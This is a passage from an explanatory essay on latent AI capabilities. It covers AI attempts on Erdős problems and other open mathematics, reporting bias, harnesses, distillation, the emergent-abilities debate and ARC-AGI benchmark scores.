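Astra also solved a third, problem 1, but at a cost of $405. The software had calculated its spending at an older model's lower prices, which gave it almost twice the intended budget. Adamczewski and Bloom counted only the solutions that cost less than $300 at the correct prices. Problem 1 is about sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number in such a set of $n$ numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$, but Astra showed that no fixed fraction works.

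They then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different settings, and solved five of the 68 in total:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two of these every time. On 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures, it failed in all 172 completed attempts, so its average success rate on those problems is probably no higher than about 2%. Most of the model's success comes from a few problems that it solves reliably, so the overall score of 3% is a poor estimate of its success rate on any single problem.

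At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Much of that money went to problems that Astra never solved and to solving others more than once.

Adamczewski and Bloom regard the ability as new because only the newest model showed it. The evidence for problems 74 and 126 is fairly good. If each of the other four models had a 50% chance of solving each problem, the chance that all four would fail on both would be about 0.4%. But those failures are also quite compatible with a 10% success rate, and nobody has reported giving the older models the larger budgets and repeated attempts that Astra received.

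The models may also have found proofs that they could not write in Lean, since a budget of $300 would cover only a small part of a long formalisation. Epoch AI reports that an 18-page proof of the unit distance result took 1.2 million lines to formalise, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the proof relied on.

### Successes without failures

Most reports of AI solving open problems omit the number of problems tried. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that people announce successes and not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the computation used and the amount of human help. He keeps a public wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems.

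This bias can arise even when everyone is honest. Suppose a hundred people each try the same problem once with a model that has a 1% chance of solving it. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 63%. Anyone who succeeds can truthfully report that the model solved the problem on the first attempt, and readers who never hear about the failures may conclude that it usually does.

Adamczewski and Bloom add to Tao's list of shortcomings that the missing failures make it hard to tell when an ability appeared. They argue that without tests of different models on the same problems, nobody knows when models first became able to prove these results.

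Some failed AI attempts have also become harder to find. Epoch AI runs another benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, whose solutions a program can check. On 27 June 2026, Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts on its website, though it still records solutions and notable partial progress.

Even the number of successes is uncertain. By August 2026, Bloom's site had dozens of AI-generated proofs, and Tao notes that a substantial number of them had no expert volunteer to check them. Several submitters said they were not qualified to check the proofs themselves. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of papers that claim AI solutions to open problems, treats its results as evidence of what people claim, not as a definitive count of problems solved.

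### Problems that were open only on the website

An "open" label on Bloom's site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and not found one. Old solutions are easy to miss. A 1981 paper answered problem 1089 in a passing remark, and its authors apparently didn't realise that Erdős had asked the question. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it.

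In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that were listed as open. This was useful because mathematicians had been wasting effort on questions with known answers. But these were successful literature searches, not problems that AI had solved. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, from the following month, lists the ten as previously published solutions that the model had located.

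Kevin Barreto made a different kind of mistake on Christmas morning, when he posted a proof of problem 333 that he believed was new. Aletheia had found an existing solution a few weeks earlier, but Google DeepMind had not yet published the results.

People were wrong about Problem 397 for longer. Aletheia found a simple counterexample in December, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle later found the same one. Then somebody noticed that the problem was nearly identical to a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

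In such cases it is hard to know whether the model found the solution itself or recalled it. Feng and colleagues read through Aletheia's working and saw no sign that it had copied the solution to problem 397. Aletheia might still have seen the solution, or something close to it, during training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". If it did, its success shows that it could recall and adapt a known argument, which is a weaker ability than finding one. Feng and colleagues also found that searching for earlier solutions and working out what Erdős had meant took more effort than checking the proofs.

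Problem 728 is still the best early example of a new solution, but its wording on the website was vague. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains that the first proof settled one reading of the question, and no one was sure that reading was the right one. A further round with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced the formal proof on 6 January. Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work.

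An extract from Tao's wiki in *From Solvers to Research* lists 57 problems on which AI worked with little human help and for which nobody has found comparable published work. That count may fall as people search further. For another 24 problems, people later found comparable work. The wiki records contributions, which need not be full solutions.

Other lists have the same weakness. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, dropped a Kourovka Notebook question after its team reviewed an earlier version and found that the answer was already in the literature.

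### How much of the work was the model's

The same extract lists 116 problems on which people and AI both made significant contributions. People differ on whether to count these as AI successes.

Epoch AI has had to decide whether to credit humans or AI with solutions to its benchmark of open problems. Until September 2026 it credited AI only if the model had worked completely autonomously, and otherwise credited humans. Two decisions in August show how much the credit depended on what the mathematicians chose to say. On 11 August it credited humans with solving a problem about a finite group called $M_{23}$, after one of the solvers said that drawing a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning would be practically impossible. The next day it provisionally credited AI with constructing a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of $+1$s and $-1$s in which any two rows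 agree in exactly half their places. A researcher at Anthropic had credited that result to three people and Claude.

On 16 September, Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, but that AI did not solve alone. It relabelled several problems and suggests counting "human + AI" problems as AI solutions in any analysis with only two categories. A graph of problems solved by AI could therefore rise that month without any new solutions.

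The label also matters for measuring an overhang. If a mathematician suggests the key idea and the model works out the details, the solution shows what the two can do together, but not whether the model would have found the idea with a better prompt or more attempts. To test that, someone would have to run the model again without the mathematician's suggestions.

### First Proof

The First Proof project avoids several of these errors by using a fixed set of problems and publishing every result. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked mathematicians for questions from their own research. The mathematicians had already proved the answers in at most eight pages but had not published the proofs. The team itself ran four AI systems on ten such problems, with no human help and a 24-hour limit. About 30 experts then graded the solutions without knowing which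 system had written them.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that the referees considered correct or in need of only minor revisions. Tao puts the computing costs at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem tried, including the failures.

The score of seven out of ten on First Proof can't be compared directly with the 2 or 3% from the lists of Erdős problems. Every First Proof problem was known to have a short proof, while an open problem may need hundreds of pages or a new theory, or may be impossible to prove or disprove from the usual axioms. The First Proof score also counts a problem as solved if any of the four systems solved it. With only ten problems, the true rate for questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

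The solutions support the idea that a problem's closeness to known work matters more than its field. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting the proof of a similar result, which Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem, had already published. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. But not every success was an adaptation, since one system solved a problem about equations with random fluctuations by a new route that impressed the referees.

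The selection made some use of AI. In late April, the contributors tried their candidate problems on several models, including versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The team dropped two candidates, one because a model reduced it to a known result and one because a model found a paper that nearly answered it. None of the models solved any of the remaining ten problems. This is the opposite of the selection on Bloom's website, where the problems AI solves are the ones people hear about.

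In the April screening, public models solved none of the ten problems in half an hour. About a month later, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built on public models solved seven of the problems between them. Anyone who had relied on the April test would have badly underestimated what public AI systems could do. However, the later systems had more time, more elaborate software and, in at least one case, a stronger model, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from abilities the earlier models already had. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the academic harnesses could produce better mathematics than their underlying models, at a substantial extra cost.

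## How one system's success helps other systems solve the same problem

In March 2026, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, the two friends who had been working through the Erdős problems, got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem from FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's collection of unsolved questions. Epoch AI counted it as the first in the collection that AI had solved. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, another user got a solution from a model shortly afterwards, and three more models then solved the problem in Epoch AI's harness.

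A cluster of solutions like this has two possible explanations. The later systems may have had the ability already, and the first success only gave people a reason to try them on the problem. Or the first success may have provided something the later systems lacked, such as the main idea of the solution.

### The hypergraph problem

The problem comes from a 2019 paper by the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson. In a town, everyone belongs to at least one club. For any selection of clubs, at most $n$ people belong to exactly one of the chosen clubs. The problem is to find the largest number of people the town can have.

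For $n=2$, a town of three people works. Ann and Ben form one club, and Ben and Cara form another. Picking either club gives a count of two. Picking both also gives two, because Ben belongs to both and isn't counted.

Mathematicians call such a collection of clubs a hypergraph. A known recipe works for every $n$ and gives 60 people when $n=20$. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* asked for a program that beats the recipe by some fixed percentage for all but small $n$. Brian estimated that five to ten mathematicians had seriously tried the problem and that an expert would need one to three months to solve it. He had wondered whether GPT-5.4 Pro's approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out.

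Epoch AI gave six models four attempts each in the same harness:

| Model | Successful attempts out of 4 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 0 |

It chose the last three to find the earliest model that could solve the problem. It could not include Gemini 3 Pro because Google had withdrawn it.

Barreto and Price may have steered GPT-5.4 Pro in their conversation with it, but they took no part in the Epoch AI runs that succeeded in the harness. Those successes are evidence against the objection of a reader of the announcement, who compared GPT-5.4 Pro to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its questioner.

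### What four attempts can show

GPT-5.2 failed all four of its attempts at this problem, while GPT-5.4 solved it in two of four. A model with a success rate of $p=53\%$ would fail four times in a row with probability $(1-p)^4$, or about 5%, so four failures rule out only success rates above about 53% at the usual 95% level of confidence. GPT-5.2 could therefore have been as good at this problem as GPT-5.4. If the two were equally good and had two successes in eight attempts between them, GPT-5.4 would get both about 21% of the time.

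The results from all six models are better evidence. The three newer models produced all five successes. If all 24 attempts had been equally likely to succeed, this would happen only about 2% of the time, so the newer models were probably better at the problem.

The older models may still have been able to solve it. Twelve failures make it unlikely that their average success rate was above about 22%, but models with a 5% success rate would fail twelve times in a row more often than not. At that rate, 90 attempts would have a 99% chance of producing at least one solution, which a program could pick out. It would take about 300 failures in a row to show that a model's success rate was below 1%.

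### Could the later models have looked up the answer?

Models with web access might have copied the solution. The harness gave models a web search tool by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, but Epoch AI does not say whether the models had it in March.

There are two reasons to doubt that the later models found the original solution online. Epoch AI announced that solution and the three later ones together, so it may not have been online when the models ran. And a model that had found a finished algorithm would probably have succeeded more than once or twice in four attempts.

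Epoch AI removed the problem from the collection on 31 July 2026 because it judged the problem not notable enough. The collection's lowest category is for problems at least ten years old that two independent teams have worked on. The removal doesn't change what the runs show about the models, but it fits the earlier finding that many of the problems AI solves have had little attention. Brian thought only about ten mathematicians knew this one well.

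### What a first success passes on

Once one system solves a problem, other people know that a solution exists, and they may know where to look. The work can also produce a new published idea, a harness that works on other problems, or text for training another model. The less information a second system gets from the first, the stronger the evidence from its success that it already had the abilities it needed.

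Unless the other models found the hypergraph solution online, GPT-5.4 Pro's success gave them almost no help. Epoch AI's staff learned from it that AI could solve the problem, so they ran other models on it. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, so that model had been able to solve the problem for weeks before anyone found out.

### The unit distance conjecture

When the first solution contains an important idea, it is harder to tell whether that solution revealed an ability other systems already had or supplied what they were missing. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős made in 1946. The company had been testing the model, which it describes as general-purpose, on a collection of Erdős problems.

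The question is how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős got more pairs from the grid by using a longer distance. In a large grid of whole-number points, most points have 16 others at a distance of $\sqrt{65}$, because 65 is both $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$. Shrinking the grid by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$ makes these distances 1.

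The number 65 works well because it is the product of two suitable primes, 5 and 13. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours, but the primes get larger and so does the grid. The number of pairs therefore grows only slightly faster than $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed $\delta$ above zero, the number of pairs stays below $n^{1+\delta}$ once $n$ is large enough.

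OpenAI's model proved that, for some fixed $\delta>0$, arbitrarily large sets of $n$ points in the plane can have at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta=0.014$ works. By July, according to *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), mathematicians had raised this to about 0.036, and $\delta$ cannot exceed 1/3.

The same post gives a rough calculation that shows where the improvement comes from. A grid point can be written as $a+bi$, where $i$ is the square root of $-1$. Larger number systems add more square roots, as in $a+bi+c\sqrt3+di\sqrt3$, and each of these numbers is still a point on the plane. Let $D$ be the number of whole numbers needed to specify a point, which is called the degree. If the construction multiplies $t$ primes of typical size $T$, then roughly

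$$n \approx T^{Dt/2}, \qquad \text{neighbours per point} \approx 2^{Dt/2} = n^{\log 2/\log T}.$$

Erdős kept $D$ fixed and used more and more primes, which made $T$ grow, so the exponent $\log 2/\log T$ shrank towards zero. OpenAI's model instead kept the primes fixed and let $D$ grow, so the exponent stayed the same as $n$ grew.

### How large a hint was missing

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, traces the proof's main ideas to earlier papers in number theory. Mathematicians had already built the number systems the proof uses and applied them to other problems, such as packing spheres. The new step was to let the degree of these number systems grow in this problem.

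Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the mathematicians who wrote the remarks, thinks that she and her colleagues would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together a month earlier to look for one, though she adds that nobody had any particular reason to do that. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and failed. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found the idea "very scary" because such attempts take a long time and often come to nothing. He warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

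Sawin explains why the right approach was easy to miss. The natural first step is to replace the grid with another number system of fixed degree. Every fixed degree gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that a higher degree would help.

Timothy Gowers proposes a way to measure how much help an expert would have needed. If a hint of $k$ bits lets an expert finish a proof in time $t$, he rates the proof's difficulty at roughly

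$$2^k + t,$$

because an expert without the hint could try all $2^k$ possible hints. His first hint for the unit distance problem is to look for a counterexample, and his second is to generalise the best known construction. The third, which he got from Sawin, is to try number systems of growing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Sawin thought that even the third would probably leave more than a routine exercise. Gowers calls his own estimate speculative, but he suspects that the total hint is fairly short.

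The same measure can help to judge a second AI system. Telling the system that the conjecture is false gives it one bit, and a system that divided its effort equally between proof and disproof could do without that bit by doing twice as much work. The news is more useful to a researcher who is sure that the conjecture is true. If they would have spent 5% of their time looking for counterexamples, the news lets them do 20 times as much useful work in the same time, which makes it worth about 4.3 bits.

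OpenAI's model probably needed this hint less than most mathematicians did. Arul Shankar, who read an account of its reasoning, found that it had spent most of its effort trying to build a counterexample.

Short hints like these mostly reveal an ability, since the system still has to produce nearly all of the proof. The third hint is different because it contains the step that experts had missed. A system that succeeds only with that hint has shown that it can carry out the construction, but not that it would have thought of it.

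### A second model on the same problem

Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic employees said on X that Claude Mythos could solve the problem too. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* quotes one of them, the engineer Sholto Douglas, calling this a sign of "serious overhang" in mathematical discovery. The team reused a harness from earlier work on Erdős problem 1196, in which separate copies of the model develop approaches, one copy summarises them, and further copies each use the summaries to work on the problem independently. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model.

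The published proofs support a weaker claim than the headline. *A digestion of unit distance constructions* credits Mythos with a construction that has about $n^{1+c/\log\log\log n}$ pairs. An unsigned paper on Anthropic's website, *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, reaches a different bound by another method and does not explain how the proof was found. Both constructions beat Erdős's, which refutes the stricter claim that his growth rate was essentially the best possible. But in both, the extra exponent shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, whereas OpenAI's proof gives a fixed $\delta$ above zero.

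The Mythos construction can still reach OpenAI's full result with the more advanced number systems that OpenAI's model used. *A digestion of unit distance constructions* suggests that the Mythos construction could easily have come first, with OpenAI's following as a refinement.

This is fairly good evidence that a second model was close to a solution. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so the model may well have had the ability before OpenAI's success. But the people running Mythos knew that the conjecture was false, and it is unclear from the posts quoted by The Decoder whether they told the model. Nobody can tell how much the news helped without knowing that and the number of failed attempts.

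### An idea spreads to another problem

The unit distance proof also helped people solve another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture, which holds that a large set of numbers cannot have both few sums and few products. Adding pairs of numbers from 1 to 10, including a number to itself, gives only 19 different sums, but multiplying them gives 42 different products. The ten powers of 2 from 1 to 512 give only 19 products but 55 sums. The conjecture was that, for a large set $A$ with $|A|$ members, at least one of the two counts must be close to $|A|^2$.

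By the end of May, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues had found sets of real numbers for which both counts are at most $|A|^{2-c}$, where $c$ is a fixed positive number (*The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, 2026). Their rough calculation gives $c$ as 0.00000087. The conjecture may still be true for whole numbers, which were Erdős's main interest.

They say that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to try number systems of high degree. An older construction in whole numbers had kept both counts below $|A|^2$, but only by a logarithmic factor. The new one works in a number system of degree $d$ and reduces the number of products by a factor of at least $2^d$. Since the set has about $B^d$ members for some constant $B$, the number of products is at most about

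$$2^{-d}|A|^2 = |A|^{2-\log 2/\log B}.$$

A suitable choice of $B$ also keeps the number of sums small. As in the unit distance proof, letting the degree grow turns a constant factor per dimension into a power of the size of the set.

Bloom and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on, and it suggested a short argument that replaced a more complicated published result. They describe the rest of the final proof as almost entirely human work. The first AI success therefore gave people an idea that they used on a new problem, which is little evidence that existing models could have disproved the sum-product conjecture.

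In June, *More sum-product type counterexamples* (2026) followed with results on related questions. As such papers accumulate, it will become harder to test whether a model can discover the idea of letting the degree grow, because a new model that uses it may have read about it. To find out what models could do before May 2026, testers would need to run a model whose training data ends before then, without web access.

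### Reusing a harness

A harness can pass on useful work without passing on the answer to any particular problem. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, tested whether strong models can write harnesses that help weaker ones. They used four sets of questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. The model writing the harness, called the builder, was given 5% of the questions with their answers. It could revise the harness any number of times before the researchers ran the harness on the full test.

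The weaker model was usually GPT-5.4-mini. Its average score depended heavily on which model had written the harness:

| Builder | GPT-5.4-mini's average score |
|---|---|
| No harness | 48.8% |
| Grok-0.1 | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini itself | 68.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, low reasoning effort | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest reasoning effort | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% |
| Human designers | 93.9% |

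The best single run reached 91.2%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a harness, so a good harness helped more than switching to the larger model.

GPT-5.4-mini gained 39 points from harnesses written by GPT-5.5 and 19 points from harnesses it wrote itself. The 19-point gain is the study's best evidence of an overhang because no stronger model contributed to it. However, GPT-5.4-mini had labelled examples and tools for writing and testing code when it built those harnesses, so it was not relying only on what it already knew.

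Some of the improvement probably came from fixing simple mistakes. On one set of two-choice questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 41.2% without a harness, while guessing would score about 50%. The lower score suggests that the model was giving answers in the wrong format or consistently misreading the questions. A harness can correct both problems without adding reasoning ability.

In other cases, the harness did the reasoning. Qian and colleagues attribute most of the gains to strict answer formats, separate procedures for each type of question, and ordinary code that replaced unreliable steps. On one of the tests, many questions depended on whether a character had seen something change. Some builders wrote rules that used this to work out the answer, and GPT-5.5's harnesses averaged 100%. When the rules produce the answer, the score shows that the builder understood the test, but not whether GPT-5.4-mini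 can follow what characters believe.

Harnesses also helped a stronger model less. With the same five builders, GPT-5.4-mini gained 26 points on average, while the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 11. On the two tests where Gemini already did best, the harnesses lowered its score, from 82% to 77% and from 98% to 96%. A harness that reveals one model's abilities can therefore make another model perform worse.

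Anthropic's harness for Erdős problems comes closer to purely revealing abilities the model already has. According to The Decoder, the harness organises the work of several copies of a model and contains no mathematics of its own. If a model solves a new problem in such a harness, the ideas came from the model, although it may have needed the extra attempts and shared summaries.

### Training on another model's answers

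Developers can also change the second model itself by training it on the first model's answers, which is called distillation. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used its large reasoning model, R1, to prepare about 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned several smaller models on them. One of these, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, then solved 72.6% of the 2024 AIME problems in a single attempt. The same base model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it directly with reinforcement learning.

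Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, seems to add new abilities as well as reveal existing ones, since the distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tried.

Later work showed that much smaller sets of examples can also help. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The model then solved 15 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, up from 8. A thousand examples can hardly teach competition mathematics from scratch, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed, but they can show it how to work for longer and check its steps. The Qwen model's earlier training was extensive and included mathematics, which probably made so few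 examples more effective.

Published solutions have a similar effect when they end up in the training data of later models, even if nobody intends it. Those models may then solve the original problem by recalling the answer, which is why Epoch AI retires a problem from its collection once AI has solved it. The hypergraph problem was a useful test of other models in March 2026, but it would be a poor test of a model trained after its solution went online.

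### Recognising a flaw and finding it

In computer security, too, it is hard to separate what a model can do on its own from what it gains from an earlier success. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found many security flaws in widely used software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that some were subtle bugs that had survived for years in heavily tested programs. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and had early access to the model, considered it as good as elite security researchers, although the model did not find entirely new classes of flaw.

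If the flaws were of familiar kinds, smaller models might recognise them too. The security firm AISLE reportedly tested this by showing smaller models the relevant code. A model that recognises a flaw in code it has been given has part of the ability that Mythos Preview showed. But finding the right piece of code may have been the hard part, and the testers had already done that.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which has a serious flaw. A small model flags the flawed function 90% of the time, but it raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones. In a test that uses only the flawed function, it scores 90%. On the whole program, it raises about 500 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 550 is correct. A fair test would therefore include sound code and report how often the model wrongly flags it.

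Pointing to one function out of 10,000 takes only about 13 bits. By Gowers's measure, a small model could make up for the missing hint by checking every function, which may take little compute. The false alarms are the more serious obstacle. If an expert had to spend an hour on each alarm, one pass through the program would take about 500 hours. But if a harness could test each suspected flaw automatically and discard the false ones, the small model might find the real one without help, and its ability would count as latent.

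## Why scores and research results can jump

Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems had hardly any AI proofs in the autumn of 2025 and dozens by the following August. Scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of problems used to compare models, sometimes rise just as fast. Such a rise has four possible explanations, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What would point to it |
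|---|---|
| Someone found a new method or harness for an old model | The old model also succeeds when testers give it the new method |
| Someone tried a new class of problems | Older models solve the same problems about as often, and nobody had tried them before |
| The measure hid gradual progress | A finer measure, such as partial credit, rises steadily from one model to the next |
| The model changed | Older models fail even with the new method and a large budget, and the new model succeeds with the old method |

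Several of these explanations can be true at once. A coarse measure can make progress look sudden, but something else must have caused the progress.

### Steady progress that looks sudden

Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability $p^{50}$.

| Reliability per step | Whole task completed | Average steps before the first mistake |
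|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 9 |
| 95% | 8% | 18 |
| 97% | 22% | 25 |
| 99% | 61% | 39 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 49 |

When a model's reliability on each step rises from 95% to 99%, its success rate on the whole task rises from about 8% to about 61%. A tester who saw only those two success rates might conclude that the model had learned to do the task, but the average number of steps it completes before its first mistake would have slightly more than doubled.

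A harness could produce the same jump. If the software catches four out of five of the model's mistakes and has it redo those steps, a model that is 95% reliable on each step becomes about 99% reliable with no change to its weights. The arithmetic explains why the score rose so steeply, but it can't be used to tell who or what made the steps more reliable.

In real tasks, some steps are harder than others. A proof may have 49 routine steps that a model gets right 99.9% of the time and one hard step that it gets right 2% of the time. The model then completes the proof in about 2% of attempts. If its success rate on the hard step rises to 60%, its success rate on the whole proof rises to 57%. The average success rate per step hardly changes, because the model was already reliable on the other 49 steps. A finer measure reveals the progress only if it tracks the hard step separately.

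### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about this in 2022 and 2023, focusing on jumps that came from making models larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. In one of the paper's examples, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no sums with two- and three-digit numbers right, but accuracy rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters.

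In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that most of the jumps in scores as models got larger came from the way researchers scored the answers. An exact-match score gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 60% of the time gets the whole answer right about 8% of the time. At 90% per digit, it gets the whole answer right about 59% of the time. When they scored the GPT-3 models by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, performance improved smoothly with size.

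"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also exam, among other evidence, results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on it appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Small test sets can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions, the same score as a model with no ability at all.

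Wei replied that people often care about the strict score, because a sum with one wrong digit is no use to the person who asked for it. This is a fair point about usefulness, but whether anyone could have predicted the ability is a separate question.

Later work gave some support to each side. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Shengding Hu and colleagues sampled answers from small models until one succeeded. This showed small but consistent gains in models that ordinary tests would have scored at zero. The method uses repeated attempts, as pass@k does, but to measure a very low success rate rather than to get an answer.

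Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found a pattern closer to a real threshold. Their paper, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by how well they predicted text rather than by size. On some tests, models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level. This was still true when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones.

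The elicitation method can also change the point at which an ability appears. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task and found that the ability appeared in less capable models than it did with prompting alone. In some cases they could use this to predict an ability in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Coarse scoring explains much of the suddenness reported in 2022, but some of it remains with better measurement, and it is still difficult to predict which ability will appear at which point.

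### ARC-AGI-2: new harnesses on existing models

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, publishes benchmarks made of puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on this benchmark for less than a dollar per puzzle. The startup Poetiq built a harness in which the same model repeatedly proposes a solution, tests it and revises it. ARC Prize verified that this system scored 54%, at about $31 per puzzle. Poetiq could not alter Gemini's weights, so the 23-point gain came from the harness and a budget nearly forty times larger.

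Johan Land, an independent developer, went further in February 2026 with a system that scored 72.9% at about $39 per puzzle. ARC Prize describes it as built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with many approaches to each puzzle combined into one answer. GPT-5.2 on its own had scored at most 54.2%, in its Pro version, at about $16 per puzzle. That score understated what GPT-5.2 could do by up to 19 points.

The qualification "up to" is there because GPT-5.2 may not account for the whole gain. Land has said his approach also uses models from Google and Anthropic. If the models fail on different puzzles, combining them can produce a higher score than any of them gets alone, even if none of them has improved. To measure GPT-5.2's share of the gain, someone would have to run the system with GPT-5.2 alone.

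Later the same month, Google's new Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without a custom harness, for about a dollar per puzzle. A chart of the best score over time would show two quick rises in February, but not that the first came from developers finding a better way to use existing models and the second from Google releasing a new one. The costs help distinguish the two, since Land's approach cost more per puzzle than the models he started from, while the new model was much cheaper.

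### ARC-AGI-3: one model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying things. People can solve all the games, but the best AI score at release was about 0.5%. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%.

Part of the steepness comes from the scoring rule. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it scored each level by dividing the number of actions a person needed by the number the system needed, then squaring the result. Under this rule, a system that needs ten times as many actions as a person gets 1% for the level. Cutting that to twice as many raises the score to 25%, a 25-fold gain from a fivefold reduction in actions.

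On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. Since both scores came out on the same day, the difference cannot be due to progress over time.

The Provider Adapter harness adds context-management features, designed by OpenAI, that determine how much of the record of a long game stays in the model's context. If the notes on how a control works drop out, the model has to discover it again, which takes extra actions and lowers its score. These features can help without containing any knowledge of the games, although only the details of the software could confirm that they contain none.

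ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness uses the same software with every company's model, so the software can't explain a difference in scores. The Provider Adapter score reflects OpenAI's engineering as well as Astra's quality. Comparing it with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% would credit Astra for that engineering. OpenAI presented the benchmark as saturated. The Next Web, a technology news site, objected in a headline that the number "came from a harness, not the model".

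That headline is too strong, since nobody has shown that an older model would do well with the same features. The higher score is the relevant one for the overhang, because the features were feasible to use. A tester with only the Standard harness would have underestimated Astra by 37 points. The two harnesses measure different things, so a reported ARC-AGI-3 score means little without the name of the harness. An older OpenAI model still needs to be tested in both. If it also gained 37 points, the features would be a general aid that testers could have found some time ago, whereas a small gain would suggest that Astra was better at using them.

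### Measuring the model before anyone elicits anything

All of these scores depend on how people use the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for watching log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which doesn't. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), he divides AI development into training a base model and then eliciting its latent abilities, and he counts reinforcement learning as part of eliciting. He uses log-perplexity to measure the first part.

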